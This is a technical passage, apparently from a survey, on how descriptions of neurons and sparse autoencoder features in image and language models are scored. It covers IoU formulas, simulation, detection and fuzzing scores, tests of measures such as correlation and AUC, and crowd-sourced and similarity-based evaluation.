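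Allowing more formulas can raise the best IoU even for a unit with no clear meaning, so a higher score isn't enough to show that the longer formula is a better explanation. Mu and Andreas therefore inspected 128 units by hand and judged that 69 per cent had learned a meaningful combination and 31 per cent were polysemantic. In some of the meaningful cases, the formula approximated a concept that Broden has no label for. For example, a unit with the formula "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape" seemed to detect vertical rails.

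The same method was also applied to a language network that judged whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it. The concepts were the presence of particular words and parts of speech, and the overlap in words between the two sentences. Several units followed crude rules, such as predicting a contradiction when "sitting" appeared only in the second sentence. The network was less accurate when units with high IoUs were active (a correlation of −0.60), whereas the image classifier was more accurate when such units were active (0.31). So a unit can match a simple formula well because it has learned a bad shortcut.

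### Matching units to words

*CLIP-Dissect* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2022) removed the need for labelled images. It uses CLIP, the model that matches images with captions, to calculate how well each word on a list fits each photograph in the probing dataset. The list is usually the 20,000 most common English words. The method also records the unit's average activation on each photograph, then labels the unit with the word whose pattern of fits across the photographs best matches the pattern of the unit's activations.

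Accuracy depends heavily on how the match is measured. For output units, where the right answer is the name of the class, cosine similarity chose the correct name out of 1,000 only 16 per cent of the time, while the preferred measure did so 95 per cent of the time. The preferred measure takes the 100 photographs that excite the unit most, gives the top ones slightly more weight, and calculates how probable it is that a word describes them. It then subtracts a term for how well the word describes the top photographs of the layer's units in general. A word like "animal", which suits many units, therefore scores lower than "dog" when both fit.

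Hidden units are harder to assess because they have no correct labels to compare against. Oikarinen and Weng checked 500 randomly chosen neurons and found that CLIP-Dissect's description was a good match for 65.5 per cent. CLIP-Dissect labelled five layers of an image classifier in under four minutes, while Network Dissection took more than four hours.

It can also name concepts that are missing from the probing dataset. Using photographs that included no dogs, it found the right breed for 46 of 118 dog-breed output units. IoU would be zero for all of them.

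The method ignores where in the image a unit is active, which makes it worse at identifying low-level features. It also depends on what CLIP has learned, so Oikarinen and Weng warn that it may fail on specialised material such as astronomical images. The method always ranks some word on the list highest, even if the unit has no clear meaning or has two.

MILAN, another method from 2022, writes a free-text caption instead of choosing from a list. It learned to do this from people's descriptions of the image regions that most strongly activated various units. Oikarinen and Weng, who were comparing it with their own method, found some of its captions very accurate but many wrong or too generic, such as "vehicles" for a bus unit. It also did worse on units from a network trained on a different kind of image than MILAN had learned from.

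### Simulating a neuron from its description

Language models made it possible to automate both writing and testing descriptions. *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-4 to describe neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older and much smaller model. GPT-4 received passages of text with a neuron's activation on each token (a word or word fragment) and wrote a short description of the neuron. A model then used only this description to predict the neuron's activation on each token of other passages. The score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations, which is 1 if they rise and fall in exact proportion and about 0 if the description doesn't help predict them. Researchers call this method simulation scoring.

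Suppose a neuron's real activations on the six words "My dog chased another puppy yesterday" are 0, 8, 0, 0, 6 and 0. From the description "the word dog", the simulating model predicts 0, 10, 0, 0, 0 and 0. The correlation between the real and predicted activations is 0.76, although the description covers only one of the two words that excite the neuron. Predicting 10 instead of 8 makes no difference, because correlation ignores scale.

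In its summary of the project, OpenAI reported that over 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons had descriptions scoring at least 0.8, and that the vast majority scored poorly. GPT-4 also wrote worse descriptions than people did. Models have since become much better at writing descriptions, so these numbers are mainly of historical interest, but the score still has the same weaknesses.

In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) audited 300 of the descriptions that had scored at least 0.8. They had another model write sentences that fitted each description, and searched a large body of text for passages that made the neuron fire. On average, the neuron fired for only 64 per cent of the sentences that fitted its description (recall, which the paper calls precision), and 50 per cent of the passages that made it fire fitted the description (precision,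 which the paper calls recall). One neuron described as responding to days of the week fired for "Wednesday" but not for "Thursday".

These descriptions could score so well because the score used only ten passages per neuron, five that activated it most and five chosen at random. Huang and colleagues give the example of a neuron that fires only for "2000" but is described as "the years 2000 and 2001". The error shows up only if one of the random passages contains "2001". If one passage in 1,000 does, the chance of catching the error is about 0.5 per cent. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, also list this mixture of top and random passages among the practices that make a score unreliable.

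The mixture also makes part of the task too easy. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) re-examined 400 of OpenAI's neurons, for which GPT-4's predictions scored only 0.160. OpenAI's files list the five top passages first, and a rule based only on this order, without the descriptions or the text, scored 0.227. GPT-4 may not have used the order, but a score of 0.2 on such data is weak evidence that a description is right.

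Researchers still use simulation scoring, but the time and money it takes limit what they can do with it. For this reason, *Self-Ablating Transformers* (Ferrao, Pepper and colleagues, 2025) applied it to only one of its models, a tiny language model trained on children's stories, using GPT-4o mini to score every neuron.

### Asking which texts excite the unit

Most recent work uses tests that need less computation and don't require a prediction for every token. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) developed several of these tests for sparse autoencoder features, which can number in the millions. In detection scoring, a language model is given the description and a mixture of texts, and predicts which texts activate the feature. In fuzzing, some tokens in each text are marked, and the model judges whether they fit the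 description.

| Score | What the scoring model does | Cost per 100,000 features |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation, one token at a time | Predicts the activation on each token | $18,700 |
| Simulation, all tokens at once | The same, in a single pass | $3,600 |
| Fuzzing | Judges whether the marked tokens fit | $676 |
| Detection | Judges whether the whole text fits | $588 |
| Embedding | Measures the similarity of text and description | about $50 |

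The first four prices assume Llama 3.1 70B as the scoring model, while embedding uses a much smaller one. Fuzzing cost less than simulation but agreed better with human ratings, with a rank correlation of 0.69 against 0.60. Detection reached 0.59 and embedding 0.32.

A description that names the right word but not the right context can score well on fuzzing and badly on detection. EleutherAI, the research group behind this work, discusses a feature that fires on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The description "the word stop" is too broad because the feature doesn't fire on many texts that fit it, while "stop after don't" is too narrow because it leaves out the cases with "won't".

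Whether a test catches such mistakes depends on the texts it uses. Paulo and colleagues found that descriptions based only on a feature's top examples tended to be too specific and to miss weaker activations. A score based only on top examples would have hidden this problem. Descriptions based on the whole range of activations were sometimes too broad.

The dataset can also make a feature look dead. In a sample of 10 million tokens, 15 per cent of the features in one large sparse autoencoder never fired, but this fell to 1 per cent with text closer to the autoencoder's training data.

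### Scores in use in 2026

Researchers have varied the number of texts used in detection, how difficult they are and how the answers are combined. The simplest version measures accuracy, with guessing scoring 0.5. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) uses it to compare neurons in different models. GPT-4o mini describes a neuron, then tries to sort 20 new texts into the ten that activate it and the ten that don't. For 100 random neurons, accuracy averaged 0.866 in a model designed to have only a few neurons active at once, and between 0.565 and 0.667 in ordinary models. Paulo and colleagues had found that neurons scored well below sparse autoencoder features, but the gap may depend on how the model was trained.

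Accuracy scores vague descriptions too highly. When half the texts excite the feature, a description that fits every text gets those right and the others wrong, for an accuracy of 0.5. *Beyond Token Scale* (2026) instead uses the harmonic mean of the success rates on the two kinds of text, which gives this description a score of 0. With four texts of each kind, a description that gets all the exciting texts and half the others right scores 2 × 1 × 0.5/(1 + 0.5), or 0.67. Eight texts are too few to judge any one feature, but the score is averaged over 1,000 features.

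*Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026) uses F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, to score features in a model that handles images and text. The examples that should not fit the description are random, which makes them easy to reject. A description such as "animals" will exclude most of them even if the feature responds only to dogs. *From Input to Output* (2026) uses examples that are harder to reject. A language model writes prompts that should activate the feature and near misses that should not, and the score combines how often the feature fires on the prompts with how often it does not fire on the near misses. For a feature described as "stop after don't", a near miss might be "please stop".

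*Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tests whether a description can be used to distinguish strong activations from weak ones, which none of the tests above do. The scoring model sorts 50 documents into bins, from inactive to most active, and the score is the rank correlation between the predicted and real bins.

*ScopeSAE* (2026) has GPT-4o read a feature's top texts and grade its interpretability on a rubric, without a prediction step. This is much like a person judging by eye, but faster, and it also misses everything outside the top texts. The paper checks GPT-4o's grades against human ones. However, it samples only features that passed a filter for activation strength and number of texts, so the average grade doesn't describe the whole autoencoder.

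### Scoring without the description

A score is evidence for a description only if one can't get the same score without the description. Chen tested this on the fuzzing results stored at Neuronpedia, a website that hosts descriptions and scores for many features. In texts that activate a feature, the software marks the tokens whose activation is at least 30 per cent of the text's highest. In the other texts, it marks a fixed number of tokens, based on how many tokens are active at all in the activating texts. More tokens are usually active at all than reach the 30 per cent threshold, so the texts that don't activate the feature get 3.6 marks on average, compared with 1.9 for those that do.

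A rule that counted marks and used this fixed number reached a balanced accuracy of 0.969, while the language models that read the descriptions reached 0.838. A second rule, which used the marks but not the number, still scored 0.902 on 500 new features, compared with 0.844 for the language models.

Simulation data had a similar flaw. In 91 per cent of the stored excerpts that excite a feature, the highest activation was on the middle token, because the software had centred the excerpts on that token. Predicting a high activation on the middle token and no activation elsewhere gave an average correlation of 0.732.

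Chen's result undermines the habit of treating a score such as 0.84 as good in itself. Chen recommends reporting it next to the best score a rule can get without the description, which would take little extra work. The result doesn't mean that the language models were counting marks. When Chen removed the cues, the score of the one stored model tested in this way did not change. Chen also did not show that published rankings of autoencoders were wrong.

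### Describing what a unit does to the output

All of these scores test whether a description predicts what excites a unit. A description that does this well can still poorly predict what happens when someone changes the unit's activation. Huang and colleagues audited neurons in GPT-2 XL and found no evidence that the neurons had a causal effect matching their descriptions.

*Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) bases a unit's description on its effects instead. A language model's last step multiplies its internal state by a matrix to get a score for every token in its vocabulary. Multiplying a unit's direction by the same matrix shows which tokens the unit promotes and suppresses, and a language model turns that list into a description. This takes one matrix multiplication and no dataset. Another method, which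 takes slightly more computation, sets the unit to a high activation on 32 random prompts and records which tokens' scores change most.

Each description was tested in two ways. In the input test, a language model wrote five sentences that should activate the unit and five that should not, and the description passed if the first five had the higher average activation. In the output test, a judge saw three sets of text, one generated with the unit amplified and the other two each with a random unit amplified, and had to pick the set that matched the description. Guessing would succeed a third of the time.

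Descriptions did better on the test that matched the evidence they were based on, whether inputs or outputs. For neurons in a version of Llama 3.1 8B, 86 per cent of the input-based descriptions passed the input test, compared with 71 per cent of those from the matrix method. On the output test, for one set of sparse autoencoder features in Gemma 2, the judge picked the right text 49 per cent of the time with input-based descriptions and 57 per cent with the matrix method. Combining the two kinds of evidence generally gave the best results on both tests. The input test is lenient, however, because a description passes even if the difference in activation is tiny.

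One feature fires mainly on text about business and competition, but amplifying it makes the model write about war. Together, these two descriptions suggest that the feature promotes "war" in phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war", which would not be clear from either description alone.

Paulo and colleagues developed a related score, in which they amplify a feature while the model writes, then measure how much the resulting text raises the probability that another model assigns to the feature's description. Features with low fuzzing scores tended to score slightly higher on this test. One such feature made the model write about reputation but had no simple description in terms of inputs. A unit can therefore have a clear function even if it scores low on detection or fuzzing.

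Amplifying a unit too strongly can make a model repeat the same few words, which are easy to describe but are poor evidence of the unit's normal role. Both research groups therefore controlled how much the amplification changed the model's predictions. *From Input to Output* scores the input and output sides separately and adds a third score for whether a description of the link between them makes sense.

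### Allowing more than one meaning

A short description is a poor fit for a polysemantic unit. If it names only one of the unit's meanings, it misses texts that express the others, and if it is broad enough to cover them all, it may be so vague that it fits almost anything. OpenAI acknowledged this problem in 2023, but many of the scores above still assume one description per unit.

Formulas with OR are the most direct solution for image models. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (2023) extends them by calculating IoU for a range of activations rather than only the highest ones. For example, channel 17 might activate between 8 and 10 for dogs and between 3 and 5 for wolves. Network Dissection's threshold would select mostly dogs, but a separate formula for the lower range could identify the wolves.

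*Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (2025) addresses a different weakness, that beam search can discard a concept that would have been useful later. It calculates upper limits on the IoU a partial formula could reach, so it can rule out most formulas without testing them and still guarantee finding the best one. The guarantee covers only the labelled concepts and the chosen way of combining them, so a unit that detects vertical rails would still get a formula about cradles and buses.

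For language models, the simplest approach is to combine descriptions, as Gur-Arieh and colleagues do with descriptions of a unit's input and output. Combining them can also show that a unit has fewer meanings than it seemed to. For example, Shone and Dunlap's "John" neuron needs two descriptions of its inputs but only one of its output.

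## Which description scores pass basic tests

Scores for descriptions often disagree, so it helps to know which ones fall when a description is wrong. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, by Oikarinen and colleagues, tested 18 measures by damaging correct descriptions in two simple ways and recalculating the scores. Only five measures gave reliably lower scores in both tests.

### Two lists of numbers

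Oikarinen and colleagues could compare so many measures because nearly every evaluation of a description compares two lists of numbers. The activation vector lists the unit's activation on each input in the probing dataset. The concept vector lists a 1 for each input that fits the description and a 0 for each that doesn't, or sometimes a probability. A measure such as IoU or correlation turns the two lists into one score. Oikarinen and colleagues fitted 19 earlier evaluation methods into this form, which they call NeuronEval. The methods differ in the measure, in who or what supplies the concept vector, in whether an "input" is a whole image, a pixel or a token, and in the probing dataset.

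| Evaluation | Source of the concept vector | One number per | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating a unit's top images (Zhou and colleagues) | People | Image | Precision |
| Network Dissection | Hand-labelled pixels | Pixel | IoU |
| CLIP-Dissect | CLIP | Image | Weighted mutual information |
| Simulation scoring | A language model's predictions | Token | Correlation |
| Audit by Huang and colleagues | Generated sentences and a language model | Text | F1 |

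The form doesn't cover scores for a unit's effect on the network's output, or the evaluation used for MILAN, which compared automatic captions with human-written ones treated as correct. Oikarinen and colleagues object that many units have no single correct description.

### A neuron that responds to pets

The paper's motivating example has six images: a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. A "pets" neuron fires for the first three, so its activation vector is 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0. The concept vector for "dog" is 1, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, and the vector for "animal" is all ones. The paper uses the names precision and recall the other way round.

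| Description | Precision | Recall | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.67 (2 of 3) | 1 (2 of 2) | 0.67 (2 of 3) |
| pet | 1 (3 of 3) | 1 (3 of 3) | 1 (3 of 3) |
| animal | 1 (3 of 3) | 0.50 (3 of 6) | 0.50 (3 of 6) |

Suppose a neuron responds to every image of a pet and to no other images. Precision is the same for "pet" and "animal", because every image that excites the neuron shows both, so a researcher who relied on precision alone could choose a description that is too broad. Recall is also the same for "pet" and "dog", because every image of either excites the neuron, so relying on recall alone could lead to a description that is too narrow. IoU is highest for "pet", the correct description.

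### Removing labels and adding them

The two tests generalise this example. In the missing-labels test, the researchers changed each 1 in the concept vector to 0 with a probability of one half, which makes the description too narrow. In the extra-labels test, they changed randomly chosen 0s to 1s until the number of 1s had doubled, which makes it too broad. A useful measure should give a lower score in both cases. The researchers counted a score as lower only if it fell by more than 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1.

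They ran the tests on eight sets of real units from image and language models, including hidden and output neurons. They also simulated ideal units that fire exactly when a concept is present, with concepts ranging from very common (half of all inputs) to very rare (one in 10,000). To pass, a measure's score had to fall in more than 90 per cent of cases in both tests, for both real and simulated units. The table shows the percentage of real units for which the score fell.

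| Measure | Labels removed | Labels added | Passes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 99.4 | 99.9 | Yes |
| Cosine similarity | 99.5 | 99.3 | Yes |
| AUPRC | 95.6 | 99.5 | Yes |
| F1 | 93.7 | 99.8 | Yes |
| IoU | 93.6 | 99.8 | Yes |
| Precision | 98.7 | 0.0 | No |
| AUC | 95.0 | 59.2 | No |
| Correlation, top and random inputs | 87.8 | 60.3 | No |
| Recall | 45.7 | 99.8 | No |
| Difference in mean activation | 59.8 | 99.3 | No |
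| Spearman (rank) correlation | 64.1 | 49.2 | No |
| Accuracy | 23.8 | 70.4 | No |

Several of the five passing measures are closely related. Correlation is cosine similarity computed after subtracting each list's average from its values. F1 equals 2 × IoU / (1 + IoU), so it always ranks descriptions in the same order as IoU. AUPRC is the area under the curve of precision against recall as the cut-off for counting the concept as present varies.

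AUC is the probability that a random input that excites the unit has a higher value in the concept vector than a random input that doesn't, with ties counting as half. Randomly removing labels lowered recall for just under half the units, because it is about as likely to raise recall as to lower it.

Whether the measure behind CLIP-Dissect passed depended on the size of its penalty for broad descriptions. F1 and IoU passed on average but were less dependable than correlation. For the output neurons of one scene classifier, F1 and IoU scores fell in only 57 per cent of cases when labels were removed, compared with 99 per cent for correlation.

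Real descriptions don't go wrong at random, so the researchers repeated both tests on one image classifier with real categories instead of random labels, replacing a class with the next broader category or with its largest subcategory. The same five measures passed. The researchers call the results "essentially identical", which is too strong for some of the measures that failed. AUC still clearly failed, but it fell for 52 per cent of units with real broader categories, compared with 17 per cent with random extra labels.

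### Why rare concepts defeat accuracy and AUC

Suppose a unit has an activation of 1 for the 100 photographs of pugs in a dataset of 100,000 photographs, and 0 for the rest. One description is too broad because it covers all the pug photographs and 100 others. Another is too narrow because it covers only 50 of the pug photographs.

| Measure | Correct | Too broad | Too narrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 1 | 0.999 | 0.9995 |
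| AUC | 1 | 0.9995 | 0.75 |
| Informedness | 1 | 0.50 | 0.9995 |
| Class selectivity index | 1 | 1 | 0.999 |
| IoU | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| F1 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Correlation | 1 | 0.71 | 0.71 |

Half of the photographs that the broad description covers don't excite the unit, but its accuracy is still 0.999, because these 100 errors are few compared with the 99,800 photographs that neither excite the unit nor fit the description. AUC has the same problem. It compares the pugs with the 99,900 other photographs, of which only 100 wrongly fit the description. Those 100 tie with the pugs, which lowers AUC by only half of 100/99,900. If the unit responded to 10,000 photographs instead, and the broad description covered those and another 10,000, accuracy would be 0.90 and AUC 0.94, so the mistake would be easy to see.

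This matters most for sparse autoencoder features, since training encourages each of them to fire rarely.

Informedness and the class selectivity index were not among the 18 measures, but the same arithmetic applies to them. Informedness is a rescaled version of the average of recall and specificity, which was among the 18 and failed the missing-labels test. Informedness corrects for chance, but it still can't detect that a description is too narrow when the concept is rare. The class selectivity index would hardly change in either test. It can show that a unit prefers pugs to other photographs, but not whether "pug" is the right name for what the unit prefers.

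### Mixing top inputs with random ones

Correlation passes the tests when the inputs are a random sample of the dataset, but fails when half of them are the unit's top inputs, as in OpenAI's simulation scoring. Oikarinen and colleagues tested the mixed sample with 25 inputs from the top 0.2 per cent and 25 random ones.

All 25 top photographs for the pug unit show pugs, so the broad description is correct for all of them. Its mistakes can appear only among the 25 random photographs, each of which has about a 0.1 per cent chance of being one of the 100 that the description wrongly covers. The random sample therefore has about a 2.5 per cent chance of including any of them. In the simulations, the score fell in 2.7 per cent of trials for a unit that fires for one input in 1,000, compared with 93 per cent for a unit that fires for one in ten. Huang and colleagues had encountered the same weakness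 in their audit.

Detection scoring has the same weakness if the texts that don't activate the feature are chosen at random. With ten such texts and a concept this rare, the chance of catching the error is about 1 per cent.

Researchers can take extra inputs from the top of the range if they correct for it by giving each input less weight the more likely it was to be chosen.

Tests that use generated inputs start with labels missing from the concept vector. If a researcher generates pictures of dogs and compares them with photographs from an ordinary dataset, the photographs count as "not dog" even though some show dogs. Researchers who use these tests tend to choose measures that missing labels barely affect, such as the difference in mean activation, but those measures also can't detect a description that is too narrow. Oikarinen and colleagues recommend measuring recall on generated inputs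 and precision on existing ones, as Huang and colleagues did.

### Neurons whose function is known

A measure might fall when it should and still be poor at picking the right description from a list. To check this, the researchers used units whose function they already knew. Most were output neurons, such as the one that an image classifier uses for "pug" or the one that a language model uses to predict a particular token. They paired every neuron with every description, scored all the pairs, and checked how well each measure ranked the correct pairs above the incorrect ones. They summarised the ranking with AUPRC, for which 1 means that every correct pair came first and guessing gives about 0. These are the averages over ten combinations of model, dataset and source of labels:

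| Measure | Quality of ranking |
|---|---|
| Correlation | 0.877 |
| Cosine similarity | 0.867 |
| AUPRC | 0.841 |
| F1 and IoU | 0.814 |
| Recall | 0.804 |
| AUC | 0.765 |
| Accuracy | 0.722 |
| Precision | 0.672 |
| Correlation, top and random inputs | 0.661 |
| Spearman correlation | 0.085 |

The measures that passed both tests ranked highest. Correlation and cosine similarity probably do better than F1 and IoU because they use the activations themselves, whereas F1 and IoU need a cut-off for what counts as strong activation, and no single cut-off suits every neuron.

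Recall scored close to F1 even though it fails the missing-labels test. The scores depend heavily on whether the list of wrong descriptions includes some that are nearly right. For one ImageNet classifier with 1,000 classes, precision scored 0.999, because the wrong descriptions were all other classes and few of them resembled the right one. When the researchers added 400 broader categories, along with neurons for them, precision's score fell to 0.083, while correlation still scored 0.940.

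Adding a constant to a neuron's activations has no real effect on what a network can do, since the next layer can subtract it, but it can sharply lower the cosine similarity score. When the researchers added 1 to every activation in a model that classifies birds, the score dropped from 0.90 to 0.04, according to the paper's table (the text gives 0.99 and 0.01), and no other measure changed. The researchers therefore recommend correlation.

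### Why passing is not enough

Oikarinen and colleagues present the two tests as a minimum. Failing either is a good reason not to rely on a measure alone, but a measure that passes both may still be bad in other ways. The ranking experiment goes further, but it mostly covers output neurons, which are trained to match a class or token, and hidden neurons may behave differently.

A good measure also can't make up for bad test data. Simulation scoring uses correlation, but Chen still scored well on stored excerpts using rules that ignored the description. Chen counts a score as evidence only if the real description beats every such rule and a shuffled description does not. Descriptions can meet this requirement with better data. Chen cut excerpts from ordinary text at random positions and had a commercial model called Jev predict the activations in them. Over 49 features, the average correlation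 was 0.331 with the real descriptions and 0.013 with shuffled ones.

According to Chen, *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) found that settings changed scores more than the design of the sparse autoencoder did, and that fuzzing was the least stable score. Chen also cites two studies in which sparse autoencoders scored nearly as well when the language model's weights, or the autoencoder's own directions, were random. A description can fit a feature from one of these autoencoders well, so even a sound score for the description is weak evidence that the network learned anything.

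### Asking people about more than the top images

The tests also apply to human ratings. In the usual study, raters see a unit's top images and say whether a description fits them. This measures only precision, so "animal" would get a perfect score for a unit that responds only to dogs. The method is popular partly because nobody has to label the thousands of images that don't activate the unit.

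In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) set out to measure correlation with human labels instead. Raters on Amazon Mechanical Turk saw 15 images at a time and selected those that contained a given concept, such as "ground beetle". Each task cost $0.06, or $0.004 per image. At that rate, having three people label all 50,000 images in the probing dataset would cost $600 per neuron description. The study compared five description methods on 100 neurons from each of two image classifiers, which gave 1,000 pairs of neurons and descriptions.

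Labelling a small random sample would take less work but would provide almost no information about a rare concept. If a concept appears in one image in 1,000, a random sample of 90 images has a 91 per cent chance of containing no examples of it.

They used importance sampling to get round this. They first used SigLIP, a model similar to CLIP, to estimate how well each image fitted the description. They then chose images more often if the activation and SigLIP's estimate were both far from their averages, since these images have the greatest effect on the correlation. To correct for this uneven sampling, they weighted each label by the image's probability of being chosen in a random sample, divided by its probability in theirs. An image 50 times as likely to be chosen therefore counts for a fiftieth as much. Simulation scoring lacks this correction. The researchers estimated that importance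 sampling achieved the same accuracy with about a thirtieth of the images.

The raters also made mistakes about 13 per cent of the time in a trial with known answers. This error rate is a serious problem for rare concepts, because if only one of 1,000 images were a real example, a rater would wrongly select about 130 others.

A majority vote ignores how unlikely the concept was to begin with, so the researchers used Bayes' rule, which combines the votes with a starting probability. Suppose two raters both say that an image shows a ground beetle. If the starting probability is 1 per cent, the probability that they are right is

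(0.01 × 0.87²) / (0.01 × 0.87² + 0.99 × 0.13²) = 0.31

If SigLIP's starting probability had been 50 per cent, the answer would be 0.98. Using SigLIP's estimates as starting probabilities reduced the number of ratings needed to about a fifth.

Together the two techniques made the study about 150 times cheaper. With 90 images per pair and two raters per image, it cost $720, and the researchers estimated that the same accuracy would otherwise have cost $108,000. For the published version, *Beyond Top Activations* (2026), they measured a rater error rate of 23 per cent and used 180 images with three raters each. This version cost $2,160 instead of an estimated $90,000, or about 40 times less. Even with three times as many ratings, they expected the estimated correlations to be off by 20 to 25 per cent, up from the 12 to 16 per cent they had expected in the first version.

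### Which method's descriptions fitted best

The raters never compared the methods directly. They only labelled images, and the researchers calculated which method's descriptions best matched the activations. Linear Explanations came first in both versions of the study. In the 2025 version its average correlation was 0.195, followed by CLIP-Dissect with 0.160 and the other three with about 0.12. The 2026 results, averaged over the two classifiers, depend noticeably on the starting probabilities:

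| Method | Where the description comes from | Starting from SigLIP's estimates | Same starting probability for every image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear Explanations | The concept whose SigLIP labels best predict the activations | 0.213 | 0.114 |
| CLIP-Dissect | A word list, matched by CLIP | 0.146 | 0.098 |
| INVERT | The class label with the best AUC | 0.132 | 0.081 |
| MAIA | A language model that runs experiments on the unit | 0.113 | 0.072 |
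| Describe-and-Dissect | A language model that describes the top images | 0.104 | 0.085 |

Linear Explanations normally describes a neuron as a weighted sum of concepts, such as 3 × dog + 2 × cat, but here it could use only one concept. Oikarinen and colleagues think it did best because it is the only one of the five methods designed to fit the whole range of activations. The two methods based on language models focus on the images that activate a neuron most, so their descriptions are often too specific, and the quality varies more from neuron to neuron. These methods used Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4o, which are now old, and might do better with newer models.

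The size of the win is less certain. SigLIP helped to choose the winning descriptions, the images that people labelled and, in the third column, the starting probabilities, so a description that SigLIP scores highly has an advantage before anyone has rated an image. *Beyond Top Activations* reports in its supplement that, with the same starting probability for every image, the lead over CLIP-Dissect was no longer statistically significant for either classifier (p = 0.06 and 0.43). Two of the researchers, Oikarinen and Weng, also devised both leading methods.

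Another experiment in the supplement depends less on SigLIP. For each class in three other image datasets, the researchers found the neuron whose description was closest to the class name, then tested how well that neuron picked out the class. Neurons chosen with Linear Explanations did best on all three, but on one they beat those chosen with CLIP-Dissect by only 0.727 to 0.726. Together, the results favour Linear Explanations, though perhaps only slightly.

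Human ratings of this quality are not always worth paying for. In the validation trial, SigLIP alone was about as accurate as 800 human ratings per neuron. The researchers advise using only SigLIP for budgets below 100 ratings, combining it with people for budgets of 100 to 1,000, and using only people above that. This advice would change with better raters. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, the paid raters in the main study reached only 0.19 for one classifier and 0.27 for the other. Three of the researchers reached 0.77 when they rated images from the validation trial.

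Even the best average correlation is low, at about 0.2. Rater error is probably part of the reason, but some neurons are also hard to describe with one concept. For example, one neuron in ResNet-50, the older classifier, responds to both trains and invertebrates. No neuron tested in that network had a very high score, but several in the other classifier, a vision transformer, scored above 0.5. One of these seems to respond only to alpine ibex and mountain goats.

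## Scoring units without labels and checking the scores against people

All the scores so far need a label or description of what a unit detects, so they can miss a unit whose preference people would recognise but have no short name for. Some scores for image models need neither. If the photographs that most excite a unit look alike, or help someone predict which new photographs will excite it, the unit probably responds to something people can recognise. Researchers first tested this with people, then tried to replace the people with a program that compares images.

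### The image-choice task

In the 2023 experiment by Zimmermann and colleagues, people saw nine example images that excite a unit strongly and nine that excite it weakly, then picked which of two new images excites it more. The unit's interpretability score is the share of correct answers.

Each person answered 40 of these questions, plus five easy ones to check that they were paying attention. Thirty people saw each unit, which is enough to compare models but leaves the scores of single units uncertain. If 80 per cent of all people would answer correctly for a unit, the score from a sample of 30 will typically be off by about 7 percentage points.

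Units within a model differed considerably in how well people understood them. The researchers tried to predict these differences from simple properties of the activations, but neither how concentrated a unit's activation is in one part of the image nor how rarely the unit is active helped.

Accuracy dropped sharply even when the new images came from the 99th percentile of the unit's activations instead of the very top. Units that people had understood in the easy version were often no longer among the best understood in the harder one. The researchers found no sign that the top images formed a separate group, which could have made the harder task unfair by testing a second meaning of the unit. The distribution of activations had a single peak and tapered off smoothly.

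Because such experiments are expensive, the researchers published their 130,000 responses so that others could use them to develop an automatic substitute.

### Replacing people with a similarity measure

Klindt and colleagues used these responses to test an automatic method. Their interpretability index is the average similarity between a unit's top five images:

II(u) = (1/M) Σ sim(x_j, x_k), summed over all j and k from 1 to M, with M = 5

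The printed formula divides by the number of images rather than the number of pairs, which changes the scale of the index but not the ranking of units.

The result depends on how similarity is measured, and the researchers compared three measures. The simplest compares the average colour of two images. LPIPS, a standard measure of visual similarity, passes both images through an existing image classifier and compares the activations in several of its layers. The third measure is 1 if the images have the same class label and 0 if they don't, so this version does need labels. If channel 17's top five photographs showed four dogs and a cat, six of the ten pairs would share a label, for an average of 0.6. The colour measure might give the same photographs a low score if the dogs were different colours.

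To check the approach against people, Klindt and colleagues simulated the image-choice task. For each of the two new images, a program found the highest similarity to any of the unit's nine top images, then chose the image with the higher value. With LPIPS as the similarity measure, the program's choices matched people's with an AUC of up to 0.71 in the early layers of ResNet-50 (guessing would give 0.5). Agreement was worse in later layers, probably because units there respond more to kinds of object, and two dogs can look very different in colour, texture and pose.

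An AUC of 0.71 is modest, and it supports the index only indirectly, because the program in this test chose between images rather than computing the index. Klindt and colleagues preferred the index for their main analysis because it takes less compute and because accuracy on the simulated task was often close to the maximum, which made units hard to tell apart.

### Clusters, pairs of neurons and untrained networks

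The researchers then used the index to ask whether some directions in activation space are easier to interpret than single neurons. They found the directions with K-means, a clustering method that sorts images into K groups according to their activations across a whole layer. The centre of each group defines a direction. (Clustering the neurons themselves is a different exercise.)

In an early layer with 256 neurons, the K-means directions had a higher average index than the neurons. Their average of −0.0159 was also higher than the −0.0188 for directions from the best sparse autoencoder. The values are negative because LPIPS measures difference, so values closer to zero are better. Varying the number of groups from 128 to 512 did not affect the result.

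Part of this advantage may be built into the method. K-means groups images that produce similar responses in the layer, and LPIPS rates images as similar if they produce similar responses in another network. Early layers of different image networks tend to detect the same edges and colours, so images from one group would probably get a good LPIPS score. The human responses can't be used to check this, because they cover only single neurons in networks trained on ImageNet, while the network in this analysis was trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes.

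Klindt and colleagues interpreted the gap between directions and neurons as consistent with superposition. They also found a gap when they repeated the analysis on an untrained network with random weights. An untrained network hasn't learned any features to store in overlapping directions, so its gap must come from the images and the network's basic design. A gap in a trained network is therefore not evidence that training produced superposition.

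In the untrained network, colour was the best predictor of which images would excite a unit or direction. Training made shared labels more useful for predicting this. A better test of superposition would measure how much directions improve on neurons in label similarity, then subtract the improvement found in an untrained network. The published results are less encouraging on this point than the headline comparison, because directions had their largest advantage over neurons on colour and their smallest on labels.

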